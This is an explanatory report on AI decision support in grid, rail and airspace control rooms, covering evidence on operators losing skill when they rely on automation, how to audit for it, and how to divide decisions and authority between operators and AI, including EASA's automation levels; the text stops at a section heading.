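Recruits may never build the skill. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE, describes how new operators reason slowly through situations that experts recognise at once, and may miss new information while they concentrate on one problem. They become faster through training and feedback. Learning an unfamiliar system can take an operator months of manual studies, and a recruit who mostly approves an AI's proposals does far fewer of them.

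How fast a skill fades also depends on the person and the training. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports research by Marina Klostermann and colleagues in which people with more ability, motivation and experience were more likely to retain complex skills. Feedback during the initial training also helped. Two engineers on the same rota may lose the same skill at quite different rates, and this can be missed if skill loss is averaged across the whole control room.

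### Which skills fade first

Operators use four kinds of skill. Manual skill is the physical handling of controls. Procedural skill means carrying out known steps in the right order, such as isolating a line before a repair crew touches it. Operators need diagnostic skill to work out, for example, whether a line is overloaded or has a faulty sensor, and predictive skill to foresee which line will overload when the wind picks up in the evening.

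Manual skill seems to last best. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

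Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, but operators who work with AI are at work every day, so working pilots are a closer comparison. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which computes the steering commands, switched off. Even so, the 16 pilots made few serious errors when they flew that way.

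The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without such an error. Most of the serious errors happened because pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

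The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but this was often not enough to keep the plane at the right altitude or speed. When the altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, half of them four times or more. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

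An experimenter in the study also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Watching the automation closely may preserve some skill, but the correlation can't establish this, since pilots who find navigation hard may also be more inclined to let their minds wander.

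The study had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested them on the same tasks before they moved to automated aircraft, so it can't show how well they once did the tasks they now do poorly. It also doesn't establish whether diagnosis fades faster than prediction. For a control room, the safest reading is that operators will remember how to send a command to substation 5 long after they become unsure which command to send.

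*Flying the Needles* does not really contradict this, because a pilot can become less precise without making a serious error. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation.

### A few months of AI in endoscopy

Research on endoscopists allows a more direct test of AI, because the same doctors do the same task with and without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

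Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After introducing AI in late 2021, the centres used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

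The doctors may have lost skill, but their work changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may hurry when they have that many more patients. The researchers still found the drop after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for the pace of work because they had no data on how long each inspection took.

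Another figure from the study suggests that something else changed. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. A different mix of patients, a faster pace or a general decline in the doctors' attention could have lowered detection both with and without AI, and the figures do not separate these explanations.

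Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of almost 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. In one of the letters published in response, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. They argue that such doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching. That would be a habit of attention rather than a lost ability, and a doctor might reverse it quickly. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

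Mori also worked on a later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them improved and three got worse.

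This is not an exact replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI weakens attention only while it is in regular use, both results could be right. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%.

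Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years simply through experience, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

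The endoscopy research is therefore better evidence that operators' skills may decline than of how much they will decline. A company should not assume its operators will lose a fifth of their ability in three months, but it should measure how well they work without the AI during the period when they use it regularly, because a decline may be greatest then.

### People who learn with AI

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI repeatedly improved people's work on the task at hand, while their later unaided performance stayed flat or fell. The results varied widely with how people and AI interacted. The paper also warns that records of AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have. In a control room, a log may show that a recruit approved 500 good remedies, but not whether the recruit could have found any of them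 without AI.

Research on programmers suggests that AI use can accompany either more learning or less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analyses the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern of practice that it links to AI use. Among users with no connection to the main international student competitions, a stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill. Among newer users who reached the university competition, those who had shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better in contests without AI. The paper's explanation is that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising, and that the competition selects the first group. The users chose how to practise, so the data cannot show how much of the difference AI caused.

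AI can also help novices build a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others, and spent slightly longer on each inspection. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three doctors, so one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference.

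If the effect is real, the kind of help the AI gave may explain it. The AI marked spots on the screen, but the trainee still had to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and judge what each spot was. Each mark in effect gave the trainee feedback. An AI that presents a finished switching plan leaves trainee engineers much less to do, so they may not gain in the same way.

### Process plants and control rooms

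A closer equivalent to an AI that runs a network is advanced process control, software that continually adjusts a chemical plant's settings. Its users have long suspected that it weakens operators' skills. James Henry of Lamar University in Texas tested this with engineering students, after training them for about three weeks to run a distillation column. He then let the software run the column for different lengths of time before the students took over again.

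Dave Strobhar, who founded the industry body that commissioned the study, described the results in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). The students lost about 10% of their skill after one week. After two weeks their accuracy had dropped from 60% to about 30%, and it then stayed level however long the software ran. Strobhar expects working operators to do better than the students but follow the same pattern. That is uncertain, because the students had only three weeks of training and so had little time to consolidate their skills. He also didn't report the number of students or a margin of error. If the pattern holds for working operators, a company that first tests them after a year would miss the period when most of the loss occurs.

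Other researchers use simulated plants to study how to prevent skill loss. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 people a process-control task in three experiments and compared forms of refresher training. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) point out that some tasks, such as shutting down a plant or finding a fault in a nuclear power station, are rare. Operators may already be out of practice at these tasks before AI is introduced, and a company that tests operators only afterwards may wrongly blame the AI.

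At least one study has directly tested air traffic controllers, although it examined disuse, not AI. In *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022) tested five Dutch military controllers and trainees in a simulator. The participants handled busy traffic, then had to guide an aircraft down by radar when the landing system failed, a procedure they rarely use. Those who fell below standard trained until they reached it. The researchers planned a second test after two to four months without practice.

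The researchers found no significant differences between the two sessions, but the experiment could have detected only a very large one. Two of the five controllers were handling real traffic between the tests, and most of the group did extra training. Because the group was so small, they reported only descriptive statistics. They presented the work as a preliminary study of how to measure skill decay, and its methods are more useful to a control room than its result.

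None of these studies tested grid operators or train dispatchers. Marot and colleagues warn that grid operators could come to rely on persuasive recommendations and gradually lose their expertise, "with potentially catastrophic consequences" if the system fails. They base this warning on Bainbridge's argument and their knowledge of the job, not on measurements.

How well the other findings apply to grid engineers depends on how similar the tasks are. The pilots' navigation test is probably the best guide. Like a grid engineer, a pilot without the flight computer has to keep track of a changing situation, anticipate the next step and notice when an instrument is wrong. Endoscopy resembles the monitoring part of a grid engineer's job, but an endoscopist does not plan a sequence of actions that affect one another. Grid engineers also have a simulator in which they can check an idea before acting,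 so some errors that would be serious in a cockpit would only delay them. The finding most likely to apply is that judgement fades before skill at handling controls, though the size and speed of the loss could be very different.

### Losses that may not matter

Operators do not need to keep every skill. In some batch processes, Strobhar said, the automation has become so complex that companies accept that nobody can run the plant by hand if the automation fails. That is reasonable if the plant can stop safely. A grid company can't shut down the grid, but it can let its engineers forget how to forecast demand by hand if it has a second forecasting tool that does not depend on the AI.

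Some knowledge also becomes obsolete. Marot and colleagues expect that familiar remedies may stop working in some situations as wind and solar power change the flows on the grid. An engineer who has forgotten the standard remedy for line 7 may have lost little if it no longer relieves the overload. The ability to work out a new remedy matters more and is harder to maintain.

An apparent loss of skill may be a change in how people spend their attention. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter on the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps may spend more effort exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

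They also say that the Polish study shows such reallocation happening, but it does not show this, because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is consistent with doctors missing mainly the less important growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the figure to be strong evidence.

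Operators who work with AI can gain skills too. A dispatcher may learn that the software underestimates how long passengers take to board at one station and correct its plans accordingly. This skill improves the plans on an ordinary day but does not help when the software is down. A company should not treat a new skill as making up for a lost one unless both are useful in the same situation.

A company can let operators lose a skill if they don't need it to run the network without the AI or to catch the AI's mistakes. It should make this decision deliberately and record it, because the skill may be hard to recover once the people who could teach it have retired.

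### Auditing a control room

An audit can start from the account of what would happen if the AI stopped at the worst moment. The company then lists the skill needed for each action someone would have to take, in a form it can test. For example, it would write "find a switching action that relieves an overload within 15 minutes, using the ordinary simulator" because "knowledge of the grid" is too vague to test. If the company relies on operators to check the AI's proposals, it also lists the skills they need for that.

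Next, the company counts how often each operator uses each skill unaided in a year. A use counts only if the operator decides on an answer before seeing the AI's, so approving a proposal does not count. The company should count by person because an average can hide someone who has had no practice. It should also note how varied the cases were. None of the studies above gives a minimum number of uses needed to maintain a skill, so a low count is a reason to test the skill but does not prove that the operator has lost it.

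A company has to run the first test before it introduces the AI, or it will have no earlier result to compare with later ones. Casner and colleagues had this problem and could not tell how much skill their pilots had lost. Simulated cases are better than records of live work because the company can keep their difficulty constant while the real workload changes. The company will need several versions of the test so that operators do not remember the answers. Ten Hove and colleagues used four versions of their scenario, with different traffic but equal complexity.

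Operators should have time to study the state of the network before timing starts, because the out-of-the-loop problem needs separate takeover experiments. Examiners should also record each step, from noticing the problem to checking it, diagnosing it and acting. The pilots usually noticed the failed instrument but made mistakes afterwards, which a test of noticing alone would have missed.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, which makes sense for control rooms too. A combined figure could rise every year because the AI was improving, even as operators became less able to work alone.

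The company then repeats the test. Testing after about three months and then every year would be sensible, because Henry's students declined within two weeks, while the pilots had used automation for most of their careers. If possible, the company should introduce the AI in one control room first and, for comparison, also test operators in another that still works without it. It should compare recruits with earlier recruits at the same stage of training.

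### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A grid company has two control rooms, North and South, with 12 engineers each. It introduces an AI in North that proposes switching actions and forecasts overloads, and plans to do the same in South a year later. The table shows how often the average engineer in North used each of five skills without help.

| Skill | Unaided uses in the year before the AI | Unaided uses in the first year with the AI |
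|---|---|---|
| Sending a switching command | 200 | 200 |
| Finding a switching remedy | 25 | 2 |
| Forecasting the evening's overloads | 90 | 0 |
| Recognising a false measurement | 3 | 3 |
| Restoring the region after a blackout | 0 | 0 |

Forecasting shows the largest drop, but the company has a separate forecasting tool that would keep working without the AI, so it decides not to maintain that skill. Nobody restored the region after a blackout in either year, so the engineers need simulator training for that with or without the AI. Finding a remedy for an overload is the skill that causes concern. North had 300 overloads in each year. In the second year the engineers used the AI's remedy for 276 of them and found their own for the other 24. Three engineers handled 18 of those 24, six handled one each, and three handled none.

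Before the AI arrived, every engineer in both control rooms attempted ten simulated overloads, with a 15-minute limit on each. They repeated the test a year later with new cases.

| Control room | Solved before | Solved a year later |
|---|---|---|
| North, with the AI | 102 of 120 (85%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| South, without the AI | 102 of 120 (85%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |

South's result also fell, by five points, perhaps because the new cases were slightly harder. The AI may have caused the other ten points of North's 15-point fall. But if every attempt counts as independent, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so chance could explain the whole difference. Twenty cases per engineer would reduce the margin to about ten points. The company could also record how many minutes each solution took, to detect a gradual slowing that pass-or-fail results would miss.

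The company can change its fallback plan before it is certain. After allowing for the harder cases, North's engineers solve about 75%. On the stormy evening described earlier, two engineers could attempt eight of the 12 overloads an hour. They would now relieve about six, half of the total, down from nearly seven.

The three engineers who had found no remedies of their own during the year fell from 26 solved cases out of 30 to 15, while the three who had handled most of the unaided cases went from 25 to 24. Both groups had started at about the same level, so it is unlikely that the weaker engineers had left more of the work to the AI. Six people are too few to be sure, but the company can easily start by sharing out the unaided cases more evenly, then test the same engineers again in three months.

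## Dividing the decisions between operator and AI

Engineers who have become slower at finding remedies may also take longer to judge the ones an AI proposes, which limits the decisions a company can leave to them. Relieving congestion requires choosing which forecast to plan for, searching for remedies, weighing cost against risk, and sending an order to a power station or substation. These steps have different deadlines and require different knowledge, so a company has to assign each one separately instead of giving the whole task to the engineers or the AI.

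### Starting with the time available

Mussi and colleagues calculate the last time to decide by subtracting an action's lead time from its deadline. For example, if line 7 will trip at 14:20 and a power station needs 12 minutes to reduce its output, redispatch must start by 14:08.

The operator also needs time to review the AI's options. If a review takes six minutes, the options must arrive by 14:02 for the operator to decide by 14:08. If the AI needs four minutes to calculate the options, it must start by 13:58.

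When options arrive at 14:05, the operator needs a faster measure, such as a two-minute switching action, which would leave enough time for a six-minute review. But there may be no suitable switching action, or the equipment may not be able to switch again yet.

Alternatively, the operator can authorise a measure in advance. At 13:00, for example, the operator might allow the AI to cut a wind farm's output by up to 30 megawatts if line 7 is about to trip and there is too little time for a review. The operator still makes the decision, but an hour before the AI acts and without knowing the exact circumstances. The authorisation therefore needs limits, such as an expiry time and a list of outages that cancel it.

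These calculations depend on realistic lead and review times. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes grid operators giving switching instructions by telephone, so the lead time has to include those calls. The paper also notes that an operator can deal with only so many co-workers at once. Reviews can also queue. If two proposals arrive at 13:58 and both must be decided by 14:08, one operator would finish reviewing the first at 14:04 and the second at 14:10, two minutes late. A company should therefore calculate for its busiest hour as well as for a single overload.

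### The Joint Control Framework

Once a designer knows that a person has time for a decision, the designer must next settle what that person should see and control. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and … control systems*, proposed the Joint Control Framework as a method for doing this. Control rooms often have several automated systems that were added at different times and may not exchange information, whereas older models mostly assumed a single system working at one level of automation.

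The designer first lists the processes that need control and the people and machines that control them, then identifies the level at which each of them works. The table gives examples of what an operator might tell an AI about line 7 at each of the framework's six levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Treat this as a fire emergency, not ordinary congestion |
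| 5. Effects | What the whole activity should achieve | Keep the hospital supplied |
| 4. Values | Measures of performance and trade-offs between them | Accept a higher cost for a larger safety margin |
| 3. Generic | Types of plan that operators can reuse | Look for a switching plan before considering redispatch |
| 2. Implementation | A specific plan that respects current limits | Reconfigure substation 5 first, then substation 8 |
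| 1. Physical | The equipment itself | Leave this breaker closed |

The top two levels cover why the operator and the AI act, the middle two cover what they do, and the bottom two cover how they do it. Koster and colleagues use the same levels for power grids but call level 5 "goals".

Finally, the designer draws a timeline, which Lundberg and Johansson call a score, with time running across the page and the six levels up the side. It marks when the operator or the AI can receive information (perception points), choose what to do (decision points) and affect the process (action points). In the 14:20 example, the operator sees at 13:58 that line 7 will exceed its limit, chooses between cost and safety margin at 14:04, and then orders the power station to reduce output. The first two points are at level 4 and the order is at level 1.

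The timeline can show problems that a list of duties would miss. An operator whose screen shows only breaker positions, but who has to decide how much risk to accept, must get from level 1 to level 4 unaided. The timeline also shows when two processes need the same person at the same moment, as the two proposals at 13:58 do.

It can also show who is really in control. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a cockpit warning that tells a pilot to pull up because the ground is too close. The pilot can only obey, so in effect the machine controls the pilot. A grid operator who receives a single option 30 seconds before the deadline for deciding is in much the same position, even if the company's procedures call the response "approval".

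Lundberg and Johansson illustrated the framework with an episode from an air traffic control tower simulator and a procedure from a design for managing drone traffic. These examples show that the framework can describe shared control, but not that it helps designers divide the work better. The framework also does not specify which levels the person and the automation should each work at. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg give one answer in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, where the two work in parallel at different levels, for example one on goals and the other on plans.

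### Three patterns for grid congestion

Koster and colleagues applied the framework at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. TenneT's operators already have GridOptions, the AI tool that suggests several plans for preventing congestion up to 24 hours ahead. It shows each plan's advantages and disadvantages, so operators can compare plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. But information flows only from the tool to the operator. In Leyli-abadi and colleagues' terms, GridOptions assists an operator who keeps full control. They want the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT tries anything more advanced.

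The new designs would let operators steer the AI's search. The team held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. As an event approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but operators have less time to act. The team therefore designed a different pattern for each of three timeframes.

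In real-time repair, the AI detects that a piece of equipment has failed and that the grid has seriously breached its safety limits, and it alerts the operator. The operator decides to act at once and looks at the plans the AI had already calculated for the loss of one element. Because one element has now failed, the operator wants a plan that would also withstand the loss of a second (the N−2 condition). The operator narrows the search, for instance to one region and a limit of under five minutes, and the AI shows the remedies it finds within those limits, with their trade-offs. The operator then picks one.

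**Intraday staggered planning.** The AI warns of congestion later in the day. The operator looks through its plans and notices that most of the effective ones use the same arrangement at one substation. The operator fixes that arrangement and asks the AI for the best change at a second substation. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes both substations and asks for a further step. This produces a sequence of actions to take as conditions change. The AI then recalculates with each new forecast and alerts the operator if the plan becomes less effective.

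**Day-ahead exploration.** The AI presents four forecasts, which all show congestion but in different places and of different severity. The operator picks two that differ in important ways, and the AI finds remedies for each. The operator then has the AI test each forecast's remedies on the other forecast, to find a plan that works for both. Because there is still plenty of time, the operator waits to implement the plan and monitors whether it remains effective.

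In all three patterns the operator chooses the plan and puts it into effect, while the AI calculates, compares and monitors. The operator's part becomes more abstract as the time horizon lengthens. In real time the operator mostly narrows down a specific plan, during the day they trade cost against risk, and a day ahead they work out what kind of problem the weather might cause.

Nobody has tested whether these designs improve decisions. Two sessions at one company can show how some operators think, but not whether the patterns suit other operators or would work during an emergency. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis on the same work, also presents the patterns as a product of observation. The research was part of AI4REALNET, so it does not independently support the project's ideas about joint decisions.

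The real-time pattern needs testing most urgently, because the operator has to carry out seven of its eleven steps. The design does not specify how long each of those seven should take. If each took a minute and the AI's calculation took four, the response to an alarm at 14:00 would be ready at 14:11. A two-minute switching action could then still be completed before 14:20, but the 12-minute redispatch could not.

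In that pattern, the operator mainly narrows the search so that the AI can finish sooner. An operator who chooses the wrong region could exclude the best remedy. Faster computers would also make this step less useful, since the AI could search the whole grid in the time available. To test whether narrowing is still worthwhile, a company could run the narrow and full searches side by side and record how often the full search finds a better remedy before the decision deadline. Faster computing would have less effect on the operator's part in day-ahead exploration, because someone would still have to decide which risks justify preparation.

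### Trains and airspace sectors

Railway companies are exploring two arrangements, according to Mussi and colleagues. In one, automatic rescheduling, the AI resolves conflicts itself, and a supervisor adjusts settings such as the length of delay that triggers a new plan. The supervisor works mainly at level 4 of the framework, on priorities, while the AI handles individual trains and routes.

With joint decisions, the dispatcher and the AI both monitor traffic and can both decide how to reschedule it. The AI can help the dispatcher explore alternatives or check the dispatcher's own idea, and the dispatcher can check the AI's proposals against information the AI lacks.

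Joint decisions keep the dispatcher closer to the traffic, but unlike automatic rescheduling, they allow the dispatcher and the AI to act on the same conflict at once. Suppose an express is about to catch up with a freight train. The dispatcher holds the freight train in a siding just as the AI sends the express by a slower route. Either action alone would have resolved the conflict, but together they delay both trains. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore require two-way communication, so that each side knows what the other is doing, when and how. A simple rule would be to assign each conflict to either the dispatcher or the AI, show the assignment on the screen, and let the other side suggest actions but not take them.

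Mussi and colleagues describe a range of automation levels for managing airspace sectors. At the lowest level, the AI shows possible sector layouts on a map, and the supervisor can change them and ask for explanations. Management by consent is in the middle. With full automation, the AI changes the sectors itself, and the supervisor can only revise the result afterwards.

The best way to divide the decision may depend on how much time is available. If the military will close part of the airspace in two hours, the supervisor has time to compare layouts and consult the controllers. If a controller falls ill, the supervisor may have only minutes, and a layout prepared in advance would help more than a new set of options. Even a fully automated system can split a sector only if a qualified controller is free to take the second half.

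Checking a decision afterwards is useful only if someone can still undo it. A dispatcher can change a train's planned platform until shortly before it arrives, but can't easily bring back a train that has already taken the wrong branch at a junction. Similarly, once controllers have taken over aircraft in a merged sector, splitting it again means another round of handovers. A company can safely let the AI act first when mistakes are easy to reverse, but should be more cautious when they are hard to reverse, even if there is just as much time for review.

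The railway and airspace arrangements come from use cases that researchers wrote with network companies. These use cases describe what the companies might want and do not report results from a control room. Mussi and colleagues also leave open how far people can effectively oversee such systems.

### Aviation's levels of teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more formal scale for dividing authority between people and AI. EASA (2026) described its four current levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. The finer divisions in the table come from the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The airspace examples are only illustrations.

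| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software sorts traffic records overnight |
| 1A | AI improves the information a person works with | A map highlights a sector that is filling up |
| 1B | AI helps a person choose, and the person decides and acts | AI recommends a split, and the supervisor makes it |
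| 2A, cooperation | AI carries out tasks fixed in advance to help a person reach a goal | AI merges quiet sectors at night under rules set beforehand |
| 2B, collaboration | A person and AI pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go | AI takes over the northern sectors while the supervisor handles an emergency in the south |
| 3A | AI decides and acts with full authority, and a person safeguards it remotely | AI manages all sectors, and a supervisor elsewhere can step in |
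| 3B | AI decides and acts without a person | AI manages all sectors alone |

The most important boundaries are between levels 1 and 2 and between levels 2 and 3. At level 1 the person carries out every action. At level 2 the AI can select and carry out actions itself, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3 the AI has full authority. Under EASA's 2024 paper, the person is accountable throughout level 2, including for actions the AI selected, so they must be able to override the AI in practice.

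On this scale, management by consent is probably level 2, because the AI carries out the action after the supervisor approves it. An AI whose decisions the supervisor can revise only afterwards is closer to level 3. TenneT's three patterns would be level 1, because the operator makes each decision and carries it out. Koster and colleagues call these patterns human-AI teaming, but by "teaming" they mean a two-way exchange of ideas, while EASA's level 2 also involves giving the AI some authority to act. A company buying a "teaming" system should therefore check whether the AI will have that authority.

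EASA also distinguishes the allocation scheme, which is the set of tasks the AI may ever perform, from the allocation pattern, which is the set it is performing at a given moment. For example, an AI's scheme might cover all sectors above a certain height, while its pattern on a busy morning covers only two of them. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The pattern is set in advance at 2A but can change during operation at 2B, so 2B needs rules about who may change it. At any moment, each task belongs to either the person or the AI, never both. This rule would have prevented the double delay to the express and the freight train.

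EASA's 2024 guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency added level 3, the highest, in a draft third issue, with comments open until 12 August. The draft proposes two ways to oversee level 3 systems, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about it. A person could intervene only when the system raises an alert, or a separate automated system could monitor it. The first option depends on the AI detecting when it needs help, and the second depends on another machine, which also needs testing.

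Neither issue of the concept paper is binding. EASA's draft specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU's AI Act, are a step towards binding rules. The agency published them in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation. The November draft covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, so it offers little guidance to a company that wants to automate sector planning completely.

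### Giving each side what it does best

EASA's scale describes how much authority an AI has, but a company still has to decide which tasks to give it. Researchers call this function allocation. One well-known approach goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 listed what machines do better and what people do better. Mussi and colleagues similarly propose that AI should handle work that needs speed and precision, while people keep decisions that need judgement, ethical reasoning and an understanding of the situation.

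The approach is attractive because adding a person to a task that the AI does better tends to make the result worse, according to the meta-analysis of people working with AI.

Suppose, however, that a grid company applies the rule strictly and compares its engineers with the AI on each task. It finds that the AI is better at watching the lines, forecasting overloads, finding switching actions and simulating them. The engineers keep telephone calls from outside, alarms that the AI can't classify, and the approval of expensive measures. Each choice looks sensible, but the engineers are left with the kind of arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge warned about.

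The tasks left to the engineer also depend on the ones the AI took over. When the fire service asks the company to switch off two lines, the engineer has to know which other lines are heavily loaded and which remedies are still available. Engineers used to learn this by watching the grid and searching for remedies themselves. After a quiet shift of answering calls, they would have to work it out while the fire service waits. A comparison of separate tasks would not reveal this dependence, because it would measure how well engineers judge a request when they already know the state of the grid.

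The abilities on the list also change. AI improves, so each time the company compares it with the engineers, it is likely to take another task away from them. Their skill at the tasks they have lost may fade, which makes the AI's advantage look larger in the next comparison. The company could apply the rule correctly every time and still leave the engineers with a role that nobody designed.

Lundberg and Johansson describe a long debate over such lists. Critics have warned against dividing control by simple categories, and researchers in cognitive systems engineering hold that designers can understand how people and machines perform only by studying them together. Every division also creates a point where one side has to pass information to the other. If the AI finds a remedy and the engineer approves it, the engineer needs to know why the AI rejected the alternatives. A comparison of search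 speeds would leave out the time the engineer needs to learn this.

Mussi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They argue that the operator's tasks "must combine to form a psychologically sensible role", which the AI should support. Operators should understand the purpose of each task and how their work relates to that of colleagues and the AI. When the AI asks for information, for example, the operator should be able to see why. Their argument draws on research into motivation at work. It is plausible, but they do not report a control-room trial comparing a coherent role with a set of leftover tasks.

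Giving people a coherent role can also worsen results, because the role may include tasks that the AI does better. In the earlier example, having engineers approve every remedy left four more overloads in every hundred unrelieved. The company can reduce this harm by giving people the decisions that leave time to correct a mistake. An engineer who chooses a poor plan the day before can still change it after the next forecast, but there is rarely time to correct a mistake made five minutes before a line trips.

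### Dividing one evening's decisions

A grid company expecting a storm tomorrow evening might divide the work as follows.

| Decision | Time for review | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Which storm forecasts to prepare for | Hours | The engineer chooses, and the AI calculates remedies for each |
| How much to spend on a larger safety margin | Hours | The engineer decides after the AI shows the costs |
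| Whether to start redispatch | At least six minutes | The AI proposes, and the engineer approves |
| What to do when an overload leaves less time | Under six minutes | The AI acts within limits the engineer approved that afternoon |
| Whether to switch off lines for the fire service | Depends on the fire | The engineer decides, and the AI simulates the consequences |
| When to disconnect a line that has become too hot | None | Protection equipment acts alone |

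The engineer's tasks now support one another. An engineer who has compared the forecasts and set the limits for automatic action already knows which lines are vulnerable when the fire service calls. Letting the AI choose the forecasts as well would save the engineer some time but remove much of that preparation. Before transferring any task, the company should work out what the engineer would no longer know and which of the remaining decisions depend on that knowledge.

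The division also depends on who is on shift. If one engineer plans in the afternoon and another takes over at 18:00, the second has not chosen the forecasts or set the limits. To address a related problem, Koster and colleagues propose a single screen that covers the next 48 hours, with the chosen plans lined up beneath the congestion they should prevent. Such a screen could show the second engineer what the first decided, but the first would still have to explain why, in conversation or in a written note. The second engineer should also confirm the limits before the AI may act on them.

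## Setting the rules for handing over control

A division of work that suits the afternoon may not suit the evening. By then the engineer may be dealing with two faults at once, or the AI may face a combination of outages that it handles badly. The company therefore needs rules for who may change the division during a shift, what prompts a change, and how long the AI waits for an answer before it acts alone.

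### Who may change the level, and on what signal

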